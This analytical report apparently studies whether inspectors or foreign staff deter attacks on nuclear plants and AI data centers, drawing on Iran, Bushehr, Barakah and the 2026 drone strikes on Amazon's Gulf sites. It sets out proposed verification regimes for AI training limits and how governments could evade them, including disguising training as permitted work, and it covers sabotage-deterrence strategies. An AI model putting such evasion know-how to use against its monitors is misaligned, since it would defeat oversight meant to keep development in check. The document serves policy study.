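The IAEA issued a critical report on Iran on 31 May 2025, and on 12 June its Board declared Iran in breach of its non-proliferation obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day. Iran complained that the report had effectively paved the way for the bombing, according to The New Arab's *IAEA pulls inspectors from Iran as standoff over access drags on*. The hardline newspaper Kayhan accused Grossi of spying for Israel and called for his execution, according to The Truth International's *Parliament suspends cooperation with nuclear watchdog amid rising tensions*.

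The spying charge came without evidence. The complaint about the report is harder to dismiss, although Israel had prepared for such a strike for years and probably did not need the agency's help to decide on one. An honest official finding that a country has broken its commitments can help an attacker, because it makes other governments less likely to punish an attack on that country.

Iran's parliament passed a law suspending cooperation on 25 June, the day after the ceasefire, and the president approved it a week later. According to the Stimson Center, an American research institute, the law banned new surveillance cameras, access for inspectors and reporting. Ynetnews' *Iran bars UN inspectors from nuclear sites after Israeli, US strikes* reported that Iran's Foreign Ministry spokesman asked how anyone could expect Iran to guarantee the inspectors' safety when the sites they monitored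 had been attacked. The last team left on 4 July. Stimson says Iran expelled the inspectors, while the New Arab says the agency withdrew them.

The agency resumed inspections and had made about a dozen by November 2025, but none at Fordow, Natanz or Isfahan, according to Iran International's *UN watchdog presses Iran to restore nuclear site access* (2025). A Cairo agreement to restore access collapsed after Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of UN sanctions. Israel and the United States went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026 and attacked the same sites. In mid-2026 the agency still could not say what had happened to the enriched uranium. The first bombing had left the world unable to see most of Iran's programme, and that uncertainty was one of the arguments for the second.

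### The Russians at Bushehr

Bushehr, on the Gulf coast, has one working reactor of the same type as those at Zaporizhzhia. Rosatom completed it and is building two more. RBC-Ukraine reported that President Putin said in June 2025 that more than 200 Russian specialists were at the plant and that Israel's leaders had agreed to ensure their safety. L'Orient Today reports a higher figure from Putin of up to 600 people, including 250 permanent staff. Some temporary staff left during the war, but the core staff stayed.

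On 19 June an Israeli military spokesperson said that Israel had struck Bushehr. According to The Financial Express' *Israel says 'it was a mistake' to say Iran's Bushehr was hit*, an official soon called the statement "a mistake" but would not confirm or deny a strike. The IAEA later said that nobody had targeted Iran's power reactor. As Putin described it, Israel's promise covered the workers and did not mention the plant.

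The war of 2026 came much closer. The table combines Rosatom's staff numbers with the reported strikes. The staff numbers for 27 March and 4 April are estimates based on the evacuations.

| Date in 2026 | Russians at the plant | Reported event |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February | 639 after the first evacuation | Strike a few hundred metres away |
| 17 March | About 480 | Projectile destroyed a structure 350 metres from the reactor |
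| 24 March | About 480 | Projectile landed near the plant |
| 27 March | About 320 | Projectile landed near the plant |
| 4 April | About 300, of whom 198 left that day | Fragment killed an Iranian guard |

Russia protested repeatedly. The Jerusalem Post, citing one unnamed source, reported that Russia had formally complained to Israel about a strike in the residential area where the plant's workers lived. Before the 17 March incident, Rosatom's head, Likhachev, had said that explosions had blown out windows but that the parties were refraining from direct attacks on the plant, "at least for now", according to World Nuclear News' *Construction of Bushehr nuclear power units 'remains a priority'*.

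The United States has made no publicly known promise like Israel's. Axios' *Trump threatens to "obliterate" Iran's energy and water infrastructure* (2026) reported that President Trump threatened on 30 March to "completely obliterate" Iran's power, energy and water infrastructure. Carrying out this threat could have cut Bushehr's off-site power even if no bomb hit the plant.

Russia then decided to remove most of the people who might have acted as a tripwire. Reuters (2026) reported that it planned to ask both attackers for a ceasefire along the evacuation route. Israeli officers reportedly coordinated the departure on 4 April with Russian officials (The Times of Israel, *Russia said coordinating with IDF on evacuation of workers*, 2026). Even so, the strike that killed the guard came about 20 minutes before the buses left. Likhachev told Vesti in October that only 20 Russians remained at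 the lowest point. RIA Novosti reported that there were 180 again by 13 November and that Rosatom planned to increase that to 300.

### Staff, radiation or relations with Moscow?

If the Russian workers had been the main reason for restraint, attackers would probably have become bolder as the workers left. But the reactor escaped a direct hit even after the number of Russians at the site fell from 639 to 20. This is only weak evidence against the tripwire effect. An official ceasefire was in force by mid-May, so attackers had only a few weeks to act while fewer Russians were there, and even 20 deaths would have caused a crisis with Moscow.

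The danger of radiation explains more of the pattern. *Another Russia-Linked Nuclear Power Plant Is at Risk From War* (2026), an opinion article in The Moscow Times, cites Rosatom's figures of about 70 tonnes of fuel in Bushehr's reactor and 210 tonnes of spent fuel at the site. A serious release could contaminate the Gulf, which supplies drinking water to the Arab states along it, including US partners. Iraq repeatedly bombed Bushehr in the 1980s, when the plant was unfinished and had no fuel in its reactors (Gambrell, *What to know about Iran's Bushehr nuclear power plant*, 2026).

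The choice of targets in June 2025 also fits this explanation. Israel bombed the unfinished Khondab research reactor, which contained no nuclear material, but nobody attacked the working research reactor in Tehran. Iranians run the Tehran reactor, so the presence of Russian staff cannot be the reason it was spared.

Attackers also had little to gain from striking Bushehr, so it would not have taken much to restrain them. The plant supplies only 1 to 2 percent of Iran's electricity and, unlike the enrichment plants, has no direct link to a possible weapons programme.

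The effect of the staff's presence is hard to separate from the effect of relations with Moscow, because the workers could act as a tripwire only if Israel cared how Russia would respond. Israel's promise in 2025 and the coordinated evacuation in 2026 suggest that it did. But a government can avoid killing another country's citizens by letting them leave, which makes the building no safer. Most likely, the radiation risk and the reactor's low military value protected it, while the Russians made the attackers more careful about where and when they struck nearby.

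Even that assumes the attackers fired everything that landed near the plant. World Nuclear News' *'Projectile' hit 350 metres from Bushehr nuclear reactor* reported that Iran's atomic energy organisation said the incident of 17 March caused no damage, while the IAEA confirmed that a structure was gone. Gambrell noted that nobody had identified the projectile. Air defences protected a navy base and an airport in the area, and debris from interceptions had caused damage elsewhere in the region. A resident monitor could have helped by photographing the fragments that day, as the team at Zaporizhzhia did in April 2024.

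### The drone at Barakah

On 17 May 2026 a drone set fire to an electrical generator outside the inner perimeter of the UAE's Barakah nuclear plant. Unit 3 lost external power and relied on emergency diesel generators for about 24 hours, according to the Arms Control Association's *Drone Strike on UAE Nuclear Plant Raises Concerns* (2026). Nobody was hurt and radiation levels stayed normal. A long loss of cooling would have been far more urgent at Barakah than at Zaporizhzhia because Barakah's reactors were operating.

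South Korea's state utility built the plant and owns part of the company that runs it, and Koreans have worked there alongside Emiratis and other foreigners. The Koreans' presence probably did little to deter an attack, because South Korea was not a party to the war and whoever launched the drone had little reason to expect South Korean retaliation.

The UAE said that six drones had come from Iraq. That pointed to militias backed by Iran, but the Arms Control Association noted that nobody had independently verified who was responsible. Grossi offered to send safety experts, but did not name an attacker in the briefing that World Nuclear News' *Grossi warns at Security Council against attacks on nuclear plants* describes. (The UN's own press summary opens by calling the drones Iranian.)

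The United Nations' *Disaster Narrowly Averted in United Arab Emirates* records that at the Security Council's emergency meeting on 19 May, the American representative blamed Iran, "either directly or indirectly through proxies". Bahrain accused Iran of systematic escalation, and Britain told it to stop all attacks. Russia agreed that such attacks were unacceptable, then raised the American and Israeli strikes on Iran in June 2025. China said the United States and Israel had started the current war illegally. The National (2026) reported that the UAE called attacks on nuclear plants a "red line" and reserved the right to defend itself.

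A week later the members of the UN Security Council agreed on the *Security Council Press Statement on Attack at Barakah Nuclear Plant*, which condemned the "egregious drone attack" in the strongest terms and called it "a flagrant violation of international law". The statement demanded an immediate and permanent end to attacks on civilians and civilian infrastructure in the UAE, but did not say who had carried out the attack.

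None of the Council's meetings on Zaporizhzhia between 2022 and 2024 produced a comparable statement. Several members' speeches were as strong as the Barakah statement, but the Council as a body neither condemned an attack on the plant nor endorsed the five principles. Russia, as a party to that dispute, could block any common statement. It could join the one on Barakah because the Council, like Grossi, blamed nobody. The Council thus spoke much more firmly about one damaged generator than it had about years of shelling, drones and power cuts at Zaporizhzhia.

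The condemnation probably did little harm to the attacker. Governments that already blamed Iran continued to do so, and the text did not commit the others to impose any penalty. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint statement The attack on the Barakah Nuclear Plant* later called for stronger physical protection, emergency preparation and resilience, which would help protect against any attacker.

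### What the cases can support

The table includes Zaporizhzhia for comparison. The entries for gain are judgements, and the attackers might have disagreed with them.

| Site | Outsiders and their sponsor | Attacker's likely gain | Radiation risk | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran's enrichment sites, June 2025 | IAEA inspectors of several nationalities, based in Tehran | Large: delaying a possible bomb | Mostly local | Heavy bombing |
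| Bushehr, June 2025 | 200 to 600 Russians, backed by Moscow | Small | Severe and regional | No confirmed strike |
| Bushehr, 2026 | 639 Russians, later 20, backed by Moscow | Small at the reactor, larger at military sites nearby | Severe and regional | Repeated strikes nearby, reactor intact |
| Barakah, May 2026 | Korean and other foreign employees, no IAEA team | Pressure on a partner of the United States | Severe and regional | Generator hit, about a day on diesel |
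| Zaporizhzhia, since September 2022 | A few resident IAEA experts of several nationalities | Small at the reactors, larger on the grid | Serious, but lower than at a running plant | Some hits on the site, many power losses |

The attackers' gain and the radiation risk predict these outcomes fairly well, even without considering whether outsiders were present. Attackers bombed the target itself when the gain was large and the likely release small, and mostly hit things around the reactor when the gain was small and a release could have been severe. But gain and risk vary together across the table's five rows, so we can't tell from them which mattered more, or measure any smaller effect the people present may have had.

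Bushehr is the only case with a large group of citizens from one great power, Russia, which was on good enough terms with Israel to ask for promises about their safety. Using foreigners to deter an attack elsewhere would require a sponsor that the attacker both feared and could talk to. The IAEA's inspectors in Tehran came from many countries, and no government is known to have obtained a promise for them like the one Putin described.

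## 2023 to 2026: attacks on data centers and proposals to put international inspectors inside them

Eleven weeks before the drone attack on the Barakah nuclear plant in the UAE, Iranian drones hit two data centers in the same country. Both belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), the Amazon division that rents out computing power and storage. AWS confirmed that drones had "directly struck" the two sites and that a strike near a third site, in Bahrain, had damaged infrastructure there, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026).

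### The strikes on Amazon's sites

The attack came on 1 March 2026, the day after American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran retaliated with drones and missiles against the Gulf states, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes* (2026). AWS reported structural damage and disrupted power, and some sites needed fire suppression (Fortune, 2026). The attack disrupted roughly 60 AWS services, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*. Banking and payments were among the activities affected (Kahn, 2026).

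AWS divides each of its regions into "availability zones", groups of data centers with separate buildings and power supplies, so that customers can keep working if one zone fails. The strikes knocked out two of the UAE region's three zones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Separate zones protect well against fires and power cuts, which rarely affect two zones on the same day, but less well against an attacker, who can hit several at once.

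On 24 March, AWS said that service in Bahrain had been disrupted again after more drone attacks in the region (Arab News, *Amazon's cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks*, 2026). Nearly six months later, on 15 September, it announced that it could not restore data that customers had stored only in one of the three UAE zones. The Bahrain region was still effectively offline, with damage in several zones (Haranas, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, 2026). AWS gave no date for recovery, and the UAE was considering underground data centers (Tom's Hardware, *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*).

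Microsoft had already reported in 2022 that a Russian cruise missile attack early in the war targeted a Ukrainian government data center. But the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, called the Gulf strikes the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant commercial cloud companies.

Iran confirmed that it had targeted Amazon's cloud infrastructure, Tom's Hardware reported. In *Amazon can't restore US cloud infrastructure in Bahrain, UAE after Iranian retaliation* (2026), Iran's state broadcaster Press TV presented the strikes as retaliation for American and Israeli attacks. The American armed forces use AWS to run an unclassified version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, but they did not disclose whether the attacks affected their operations.

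The strikes show that an army can disable commercial data centers for months with a few drones. They are much weaker evidence that a state would bomb a rival's AI project to stop it, because the known disruption was mostly to ordinary business, including ride sharing and food delivery.

Iran admitted the attack, so identifying the attacker required no investigation. The Security Council's later statement on Barakah also covered civilian infrastructure in the UAE. That would include a purely civilian data center, but it is less clear whether it would include one with some military customers.

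### When a data center becomes a lawful target

Data centers have no equivalent of the special protection that Article 56 of Additional Protocol I gives nuclear power stations, so the ordinary law of targeting applies. Article 52 allows attacks only on military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. Iran signed the Protocol but never ratified it, though lawyers generally regard this definition as customary law, which binds Iran anyway.

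Lawyers call a building with both civilian and military users "dual-use", although the Protocol has no such category. If the military use meets both parts of the definition, the building is a military objective even when most of its users are civilians. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), which a group of legal experts wrote at the invitation of NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia, applies this rule to computer infrastructure.

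An attacker must still weigh harm to civilians, including the data center's users, against military advantage. It must also take feasible precautions and hit only the military part if it can separate that part from the rest. After NATO bombed Serbian state television in Belgrade in 1999, killing 16 people, a committee advising the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal applied similar reasoning. It thought the building was a legitimate target if it formed part of the military communications network, but doubted that broadcasting propaganda alone would have made it one.

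Cloud computing makes these judgements harder because work can move between buildings. An attacker needs evidence about the particular site, since a military contract with Amazon does not make every Amazon data center a military objective, and outsiders can rarely see whose programs are running there. Destroying one building may do little harm to armed forces that can switch to another region within minutes, while a small company with no copies elsewhere loses everything it stored there.

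The law is also unsettled on how much that loss counts. Most of the Tallinn experts did not regard data as an "object" that the law protects in its own right. The ICRC has warned that excluding essential civilian data, such as medical records, from that protection would create a serious gap.

In peacetime, a state first needs a legal basis for using force at all. Article 51 of the UN Charter permits self-defence if an armed attack occurs, and many governments accept that it also covers an attack that is about to happen. Training a powerful AI system is not an armed attack, so a state that bombed the site would have to argue that it could not defend itself if it waited until the system became a weapon. Most international lawyers reject preventive attacks of this kind.

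### Why a state might attack a rival's AI project

The idea of bombing data centers to stop dangerous AI reached a wide audience in March 2023. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, wrote in *Time* that governments should ban large training runs worldwide and be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. He feared that a sufficiently capable AI would kill everyone, no matter who built it.

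*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives another reason why states might sabotage a rival's AI project, even if its builders kept their AI under control. It defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If only one state had it, that state might quickly develop weapons that defeated its rivals' nuclear deterrents. The rivals could not rely on its promises never to use those weapons, so they would have a strong motive to sabotage the project before it succeeded.

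The three authors call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Each side knows that an attempt to dominate would provoke sabotage, so ideally neither makes one. The sabotage could start with covert interference and escalate to open cyberattacks and then bombing. The authors suggest building data centers in remote places so that an attack would kill fewer people.

They consider the most important trigger to be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and design their own successors. A lead of a few months might then become impossible to overcome. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) adds the practical argument that advanced training needs data centers so large and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground.

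Critics have disputed almost every step of the argument. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that one country would gain a decisive lead, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a gap of months into a very large one. David Abecassis of MIRI argues that a recursion might take only days or weeks, which would leave rivals no time to react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months or years.

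Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, question whether the threat would deter anyone. They argue that a government that stops its own project loses roughly what it would lose in an attack, so it might as well continue and hope to avoid one. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that some governments might continue, but argue that the threat would still force them to spend heavily on defences and push them towards less alarming methods. That is a more modest benefit than preventing superintelligence, and it depends on the attacks working. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* questions whether sabotage could reliably stop progress.

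If developers made their projects very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile attack alone, which *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes as dangerously unstable.

In the objection most relevant to inspectors, Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that neither the United States nor China can reliably see how close the other is to superintelligence. American analysts might notice China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service, mistake this for a push towards superintelligence, and recommend sabotage. They might also miss a better training method, which needs no new building. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025 partly because its developers had needed less computing power than their American competitors.

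Such doubts could also reinforce each other. A government has a reason to strike first if it expects an attack from a rival that wrongly thinks the government is close to superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility raises the risk of war, but they blame the race for superintelligence, which they say would create this danger with or without MAIM. Even if they are right about the cause, a government deciding whether to attack would still lack the information it needed.

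Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. The comparison is less encouraging than they suggest, because the uncertainty after the first bombing of Iran became an argument for the second.

### What inspectors would check

Several researchers have worked out how international inspectors could provide some of the missing information. The most detailed proposals come from MIRI and RAND. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how the United States and China could check each other's compliance, assuming that a government might spend billions of dollars on cheating.

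MIRI later turned many of these ideas into a draft treaty, published in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations (elementary calculations) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban is strict enough to have covered DeepSeek-R1, which Scher and colleagues estimate took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

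#### Chip counts

Each government would declare every group of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The declaration would give the chips' location, type, number, serial numbers and connections. Inspectors would then visit and check a random sample against the declaration.

Inspectors can detect missing chips by checking a fairly small sample. Suppose a site declares 100,000 chips but has secretly moved 1,000 of them, or 1%, off-site. The chance that 300 randomly chosen chips are all present is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the inspectors have about a 95% chance of finding that at least one is missing. If only 100 chips had been moved, they would need to check about 3,000 to have the same chance.

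Because a count shows only what was there that day, Scher and Thiergart want inspectors to install their own cameras, pointed at the chips, and to watch the gates where equipment enters and leaves. American inspectors similarly monitored the gates of a Soviet missile factory under a 1987 treaty.

#### Network links

The chips in a large training run constantly exchange gradients, the corrections to the model that each group of chips calculates. A group of chips answering users' questions in text communicates much less with anything outside the group. Inspectors could use this difference by dividing a data center into pods of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and slow connections between pods.

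For a hypothetical model with 100 billion adjustable numbers, one full set of corrections takes up about 200 gigabytes, at two bytes each. A pod generating 100,000 words a second for users sends out less than one megabyte a second. If its outside connection were limited to one megabyte a second, the pod would need more than two days to send a single set of corrections, and a training run requires many thousands of sets.

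Inspectors could check the cables and watch them with cameras, without reading any code. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the most promising methods if governments need something soon. But limiting connection speeds might prevent permitted work with images and video, which needs faster connections. Researchers are also finding ways to train models with much less communication, so a limit that is safe today might be too loose in a few years.

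#### Power draw

Sensors can record how much electricity the chips use, and training often produces a different pattern from answering questions. Inspectors who relied on these readings alone would be easy to fool. A cheating government could slow its training by 20% so that it looked like permitted work, and would probably accept the delay.

Scher and Thiergart suggest giving inspectors temporary access to the code. The inspectors would confirm that the chips were doing permitted work, record the power draw during that work, and later check only that the power draw stayed close to the recorded pattern.

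#### Workload records

The operator would also keep a register of every job its chips ran. Inspectors could rerun parts of selected jobs in a separate data center that both governments trusted and check whether the results matched. They would then add up the chip-hours used by the verified jobs. The site would pass if its remaining capacity, in chip-hours, was too small for a banned training run.

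Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) combine such checks into six layers in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They point out that inspectors have two separate tasks: to confirm that declared work is permitted, and to make sure there is no undeclared work, including at hidden sites.

| Layer | What it provides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Records of what the chips computed | A supplier could build in a secret flaw, and older chips may be insecure |
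| Network taps | Copies of data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Measurements such as power use, to compare with declared work | Needs separate trusted computers and has unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblowers | Reports from staff | Depends on how many people know, and on their loyalty |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between different people's accounts | Staff may lie successfully |
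| National intelligence | Information from spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Other governments cannot easily check it |

Baker and colleagues think that governments could start using whistleblowers and interviews with little preparation. The three technical layers could probably be evaded until engineers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart similarly estimate that governments could organise chip counts within a year, but that the most secure hardware would take several years to develop and install.

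### How often inspectors would be there

The draft treaty requires continuous verification on site, which could combine resident inspectors with cameras and sensors. A calculation shows why occasional visits would not be enough. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s, running at half their top speed, would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. At the same speed per chip, 100,000 H100s would need:

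730 days × 16 / 100,000 = 0.117 days, or 2.8 hours

A very large data center could therefore exceed the limit in about three hours. It could fit about 257 such runs into a 30-day month, so even if records accounted for 99% of its work, there could still be room for two unrecorded runs. These figures are rough, because very large groups of chips rarely work at full efficiency on one small job. But the treaty's limits would probably be hard to enforce at the largest sites through records alone, and inspectors would probably also have to restrict the network. Baker and colleagues have an easier task, because they look for the use of thousands of chips over several months.

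The draft sets a timetable for other checks:

- Governments would declare and consolidate their chips within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, and update the list at least every 90 days.
- They would give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips, and inspectors could watch the move.
- For training runs between the two limits, both American and Chinese inspectors on site would have to give approval, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026).
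- If inspectors could not verify what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

Suspected secret sites would be subject to challenge inspections, with a limit of 20 a year for each host government. The government would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it.

Under these rules, a challenge inspection needs the consensus of an Executive Council whose only initial members would be the United States and China, so each could veto an inspection of its own sites. A refusal would look suspicious, and each government would keep using its own spies and satellites, but the two countries most likely to build superintelligence would still be the hardest to inspect without their consent.

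*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends starting smaller, with trial inspections of only the largest clusters. It notes that Soviet objections to on-site inspection long held up arms control. The first agreements of the 1970s relied on satellites and other methods that did not require inspectors to enter sites.

### How to keep secrets from the inspectors

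An inspector with full access to a data center could steal its secrets. The most valuable are the AI model's code and its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Scher and Thiergart think that in some futures, governments may guard this information as closely as the location of nuclear weapons.

The simplest protection is to check things that reveal almost nothing about how a model works, such as serial numbers, cable speeds and power readings. Where inspectors need to examine training data, the draft treaty would let them do so only under supervision, with a log of what they saw. For a challenge inspection, both the inspected government and the government that requested it would have to approve the inspectors. Military and intelligence sites could rely more on automatic equipment and admit fewer foreigners.

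Reruns could reveal even less, because the trusted data center would compare the declared job with its own results and report only whether they matched. But both governments would have to believe that its hardware had no back door, which is very difficult when their own companies make the chips. Another option is to put a small, secure processor beside each AI chip inside a sealed case. The processor would check the chip's work, and the case would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart estimate that developing such a device would take one to two years, and that producing and installing it in large numbers would take another year.

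None of this hides where a data center is. Under the draft, a new international organisation would collect the lists of chips and pass everything it received to both the United States and China, so each would have an official record of the other's AI sites. This would add little for the largest sites, which satellites can already find, but it could serve as a list of targets for smaller ones. The draft treats this partly as an advantage, arguing that concentrating chips in fewer places makes them easier to watch and, if necessary, to disable.

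### Checking a promise or protecting a site

An inspector who confirms that a government is keeping its promise can reduce a rival's reason to attack. The witness and tripwire effects instead deter a rival by making the consequences of an attack worse for it.

Suppose a rival believes there is a 20% chance that a site is secretly close to superintelligence. It expects a loss of 100 if it waits and this proves true, and a cost of 15 if it attacks. Waiting has an expected loss of 0.2 × 100 = 20, so it attacks. Now suppose that inspectors find nothing. If p is the original chance of cheating and d is the chance that the inspectors would have caught it, the remaining chance is:

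p × (1 − d) / [p × (1 − d) + (1 − p)]

The figures are invented, and the formula assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm.

| Chance of catching a cheat | Remaining chance of cheating | Expected loss from waiting | Cost of attacking | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No inspectors | 20% | 20 | 15 | Attack |
| 10% | 18.4% | 18.4 | 15 | Attack |
| 40% | 13.0% | 13.0 | 15 | Wait |
| 80% | 4.8% | 4.8 | 15 | Wait |

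In this example, even fairly unreliable inspectors prevent an attack if the rival believes them. But if the inspectors discover cheating, the expected loss from waiting rises towards 100, and the case for attacking becomes much stronger. Iran similarly complained that the IAEA's critical report of May 2025 had strengthened the case for attacking it.

A clean inspection report also helps only against an attacker who fears that the other side has broken its promise. It would not have stopped Iran from striking Amazon's sites in retaliation, and it would not deter an army that wanted to capture the chips.

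Under the AI inspection proposals described here, inspectors would check whether promises are being kept. The proposals do not list protecting a data center from attack among the inspectors' tasks, either as witnesses or as a tripwire. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, comes closest. It favours transparency and verification partly to "reduce the risk of maiming datacenters that merely run consumer-facing AI services". MIRI similarly presents its treaty as a way to avoid military conflict, by giving governments an alternative to attacking on suspicion.

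Both proposals also keep attack as an option. Article XII of MIRI's draft would allow a government, as a last resort, to sabotage, seize or bomb a site if it had credible evidence of work on superintelligence. The other parties would promise not to retaliate, and the Executive Council would review whether the attack had been necessary and proportionate. Hendrycks and Khoja want rival projects to stay "visible and vulnerable to each other". If the presence of inspectors deterred attacks on a site, it would weaken the threat that MAIM depends on.

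## From 2026 onward: whether stationed monitors could protect a contested AI data center

Suppose a small neutral country hosts one of the world's largest AI training sites, with 100,000 chips. A company from one great power built it, and that power claims the site as its own. A rival fears that a model trained there will give the first power a decisive lead. All three governments let an international agency station four monitors at the site, about as many as the IAEA keeps at Zaporizhzhia.

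No published proposal seems to give monitors the job of protecting a contested AI data center. The scenario, rules and figures here are therefore this report's own analysis, except where a source is named.

Four monitors could check hardware fairly well. If reading a serial number takes five minutes, checking a random sample of 300 chips would take 25 hours of work, or just over six hours each. But if each monitor worked 42 hours a week, they could keep only one person on duty around the clock. That person would depend on cameras and alarms for everything outside one room.

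### Rewriting the five principles

| Principle at Zaporizhzhia | Version for the data center | Does it survive? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No attack from or against the plant | Nobody damages or disrupts the site, physically or through its networks, and nobody runs attacks from its computers | Against the site, yes. From the site, barely |
| 2. No heavy weapons or attack troops | The host declares its guards and air defences, and allows no other weapons and no military computing | For weapons, yes. For computing, barely |
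| 3. No risk to off-site power | Nobody endangers the listed power lines, substations, water supply and data cables | Yes, but the rival may not want it to |
| 4. Protection for essential equipment | The host protects chips, cooling, backup power, software and saved copies of the model | For equipment, yes. For software, only partly |
| 5. No action that undermines the principles | The same, and keeping monitors out of a listed room counts as a violation | Yes, and it gives the monitors something to check |

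An attack from the Zaporizhzhia plant needs a gun or a launcher, and monitors can at least hear one fire. But a data center's attack on a foreign power grid would go out through the same cables as its answers to customers. Monitors could record how much encrypted traffic left the site and where it went, but not what it did when it arrived. Scher and Thiergart suggest joint monitoring of network traffic for the narrower purpose of making it harder to move a model's weights out improperly.

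It is also unclear where such an attack begins. A model trained at the site to find software flaws could exploit them from rented computers on another continent. A rule broad enough to cover this would ban training almost any model that programs well. At most, the governments could sensibly agree to ban running attacks from the site's own computers, and the monitors would usually learn of a breach from the victim.

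The ban on attacks against the site is clearer, but it would have to leave out spying, because no great power would promise to stop watching its rival's most important project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that in a standoff based on threats of sabotage, security would have to be weak enough for countries to see each other's progress. But a break-in for spying can also help an attacker prepare for sabotage. American University's *The Evolution of Cyber Attribution* notes that the opening steps of both kinds of cyber operation look the same until the attacker activates the payload.

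The second rule improves on Grossi's wording by requiring a declared number of guards and weapons, which monitors can count. The ban on military computing would matter more, since military work can make the building a lawful target. But monitors can't tell by looking at the chips whether they are running a weapons simulation or a weather forecast.

The protection of power and cooling carries over most easily to a data center. With its cooling equipment, the site might draw 150 MW, compared with the 11 MW that Zaporizhzhia drew when its line came back in September 2026. Diesel generators burn roughly 0.2 tonnes of fuel per megawatt-hour, so running the site on them would take 30 tonnes an hour. The 100 tonnes of diesel that Zaporizhzhia reported receiving in December would last just over three hours. An attacker who cut a distant power line, as happened at Zaporizhzhia, could therefore stop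 the training, and the monitors could easily confirm the outage.

However, losing power would not be dangerous, because the chips would stop producing heat almost at once. The operators would lose only the work done since they last saved the model. Russia and Ukraine both have reason to keep the pumps at Zaporizhzhia running, but the rival in this scenario might welcome an outage.

The fourth principle works for things a camera can see but less well for software, and some sabotage happens away from the site. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* gives the example of poisoning training data on the public internet.

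None of these rules limits what the operators may train. Grossi could leave out who owns Zaporizhzhia because both governments still had reasons to avoid an accident there. But the rival fears the model itself, so it would gain little from rules that protect only the building where the model is being trained. The monitors would need a sixth rule with a limit they could measure, such as the cap on training runs in MIRI's draft treaty. MIRI similarly criticizes MAIM, the proposed sabotage standoff, for having red lines that are unclear and hard to monitor.

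### Four ways to attack the site

#### Drones and missiles

The monitors would hear the explosion and could photograph the damage within hours if the host let them in, but they would not see the launch. That matters little for a long-range missile, because radars and satellites can track it and few countries have one. After a small drone attack, the monitors could confirm the damage but not who launched the drone, as was the case for the IAEA's team in April 2024.

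Some attackers also want credit for their strikes, so a monitor would not make them more likely to be blamed. Haranas reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had struck Amazon's data centers in the Gulf because the company supported the American military.

Monitors might deter an attacker from hitting the building where they sleep. But the attacker could hit a substation instead, or phone in a warning so that people could leave before the attack destroyed the chips. Neither would be likely to kill a monitor.

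A strike on a data center achieves less if its work can move elsewhere. AWS had not restored its damaged Gulf sites after six months, but it said most of its customers had resumed operations in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy.

A training run could move in a similar way if another site had enough free chips. For a model with a trillion adjustable numbers, a saved copy with everything needed to resume training might take 14 bytes per number, or 14 terabytes. Sending it over a connection of 10 gigabits (1.25 gigabytes) a second would take just over three hours. Finding another 100,000 connected chips would be much harder. If the claimant had none to spare, a successful strike could delay the training run by many months.

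This may change as developers get better at training models across several sites. Baker and colleagues describe how training across many smaller clusters is increasingly successful, and *Against racing to AGI* predicts that progress beyond today's frontier will eventually not need big data centers. Bombing one building would then achieve less, but monitors stationed there would also have less to certify.

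#### Cyberattack

The monitors might see a training run crash or the cooling fail, but Hendrycks and colleagues point out that some cyberattacks leave few obvious signs. If an intruder slightly corrupted the training process, the operators might conclude they had trained a disappointing model.

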